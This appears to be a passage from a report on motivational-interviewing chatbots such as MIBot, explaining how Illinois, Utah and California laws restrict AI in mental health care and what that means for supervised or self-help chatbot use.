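In August 2025, Illinois adopted one of the strictest US laws on AI in therapy, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. It covers services that diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. Nobody may offer such services to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

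Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling, and for supporting work such as preparing notes, if they review the results and take responsibility for them. Clients must consent in writing before a professional uses AI in a recorded or transcribed session. Professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it.

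These rules would affect MI chatbots even when humans supervise them. Mahmood suggests MIBot would work best alongside human services, for instance by supporting clients between sessions. A licensed counsellor in Illinois who gave clients a chatbot for that purpose would probably be allowing AI to communicate with them therapeutically.

The act exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and do not claim to be therapy. A chatbot for smokers might qualify if its developer presented it as a self-help tool, but this is uncertain because helping someone with an addiction looks much like improving their behavioural health. MIBot's prompt refers to "the therapy session", which would make the exemption harder to claim.

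Other states regulate what AI products tell users. A Utah law from earlier in 2025 allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI before the first use, after a break of more than a week and whenever a user asks. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from using titles or phrases that imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care. Such a rule allows a counsellor persona in the prompt, but an agent that introduces itself to clients as "Dr. Anderson" could well break it.
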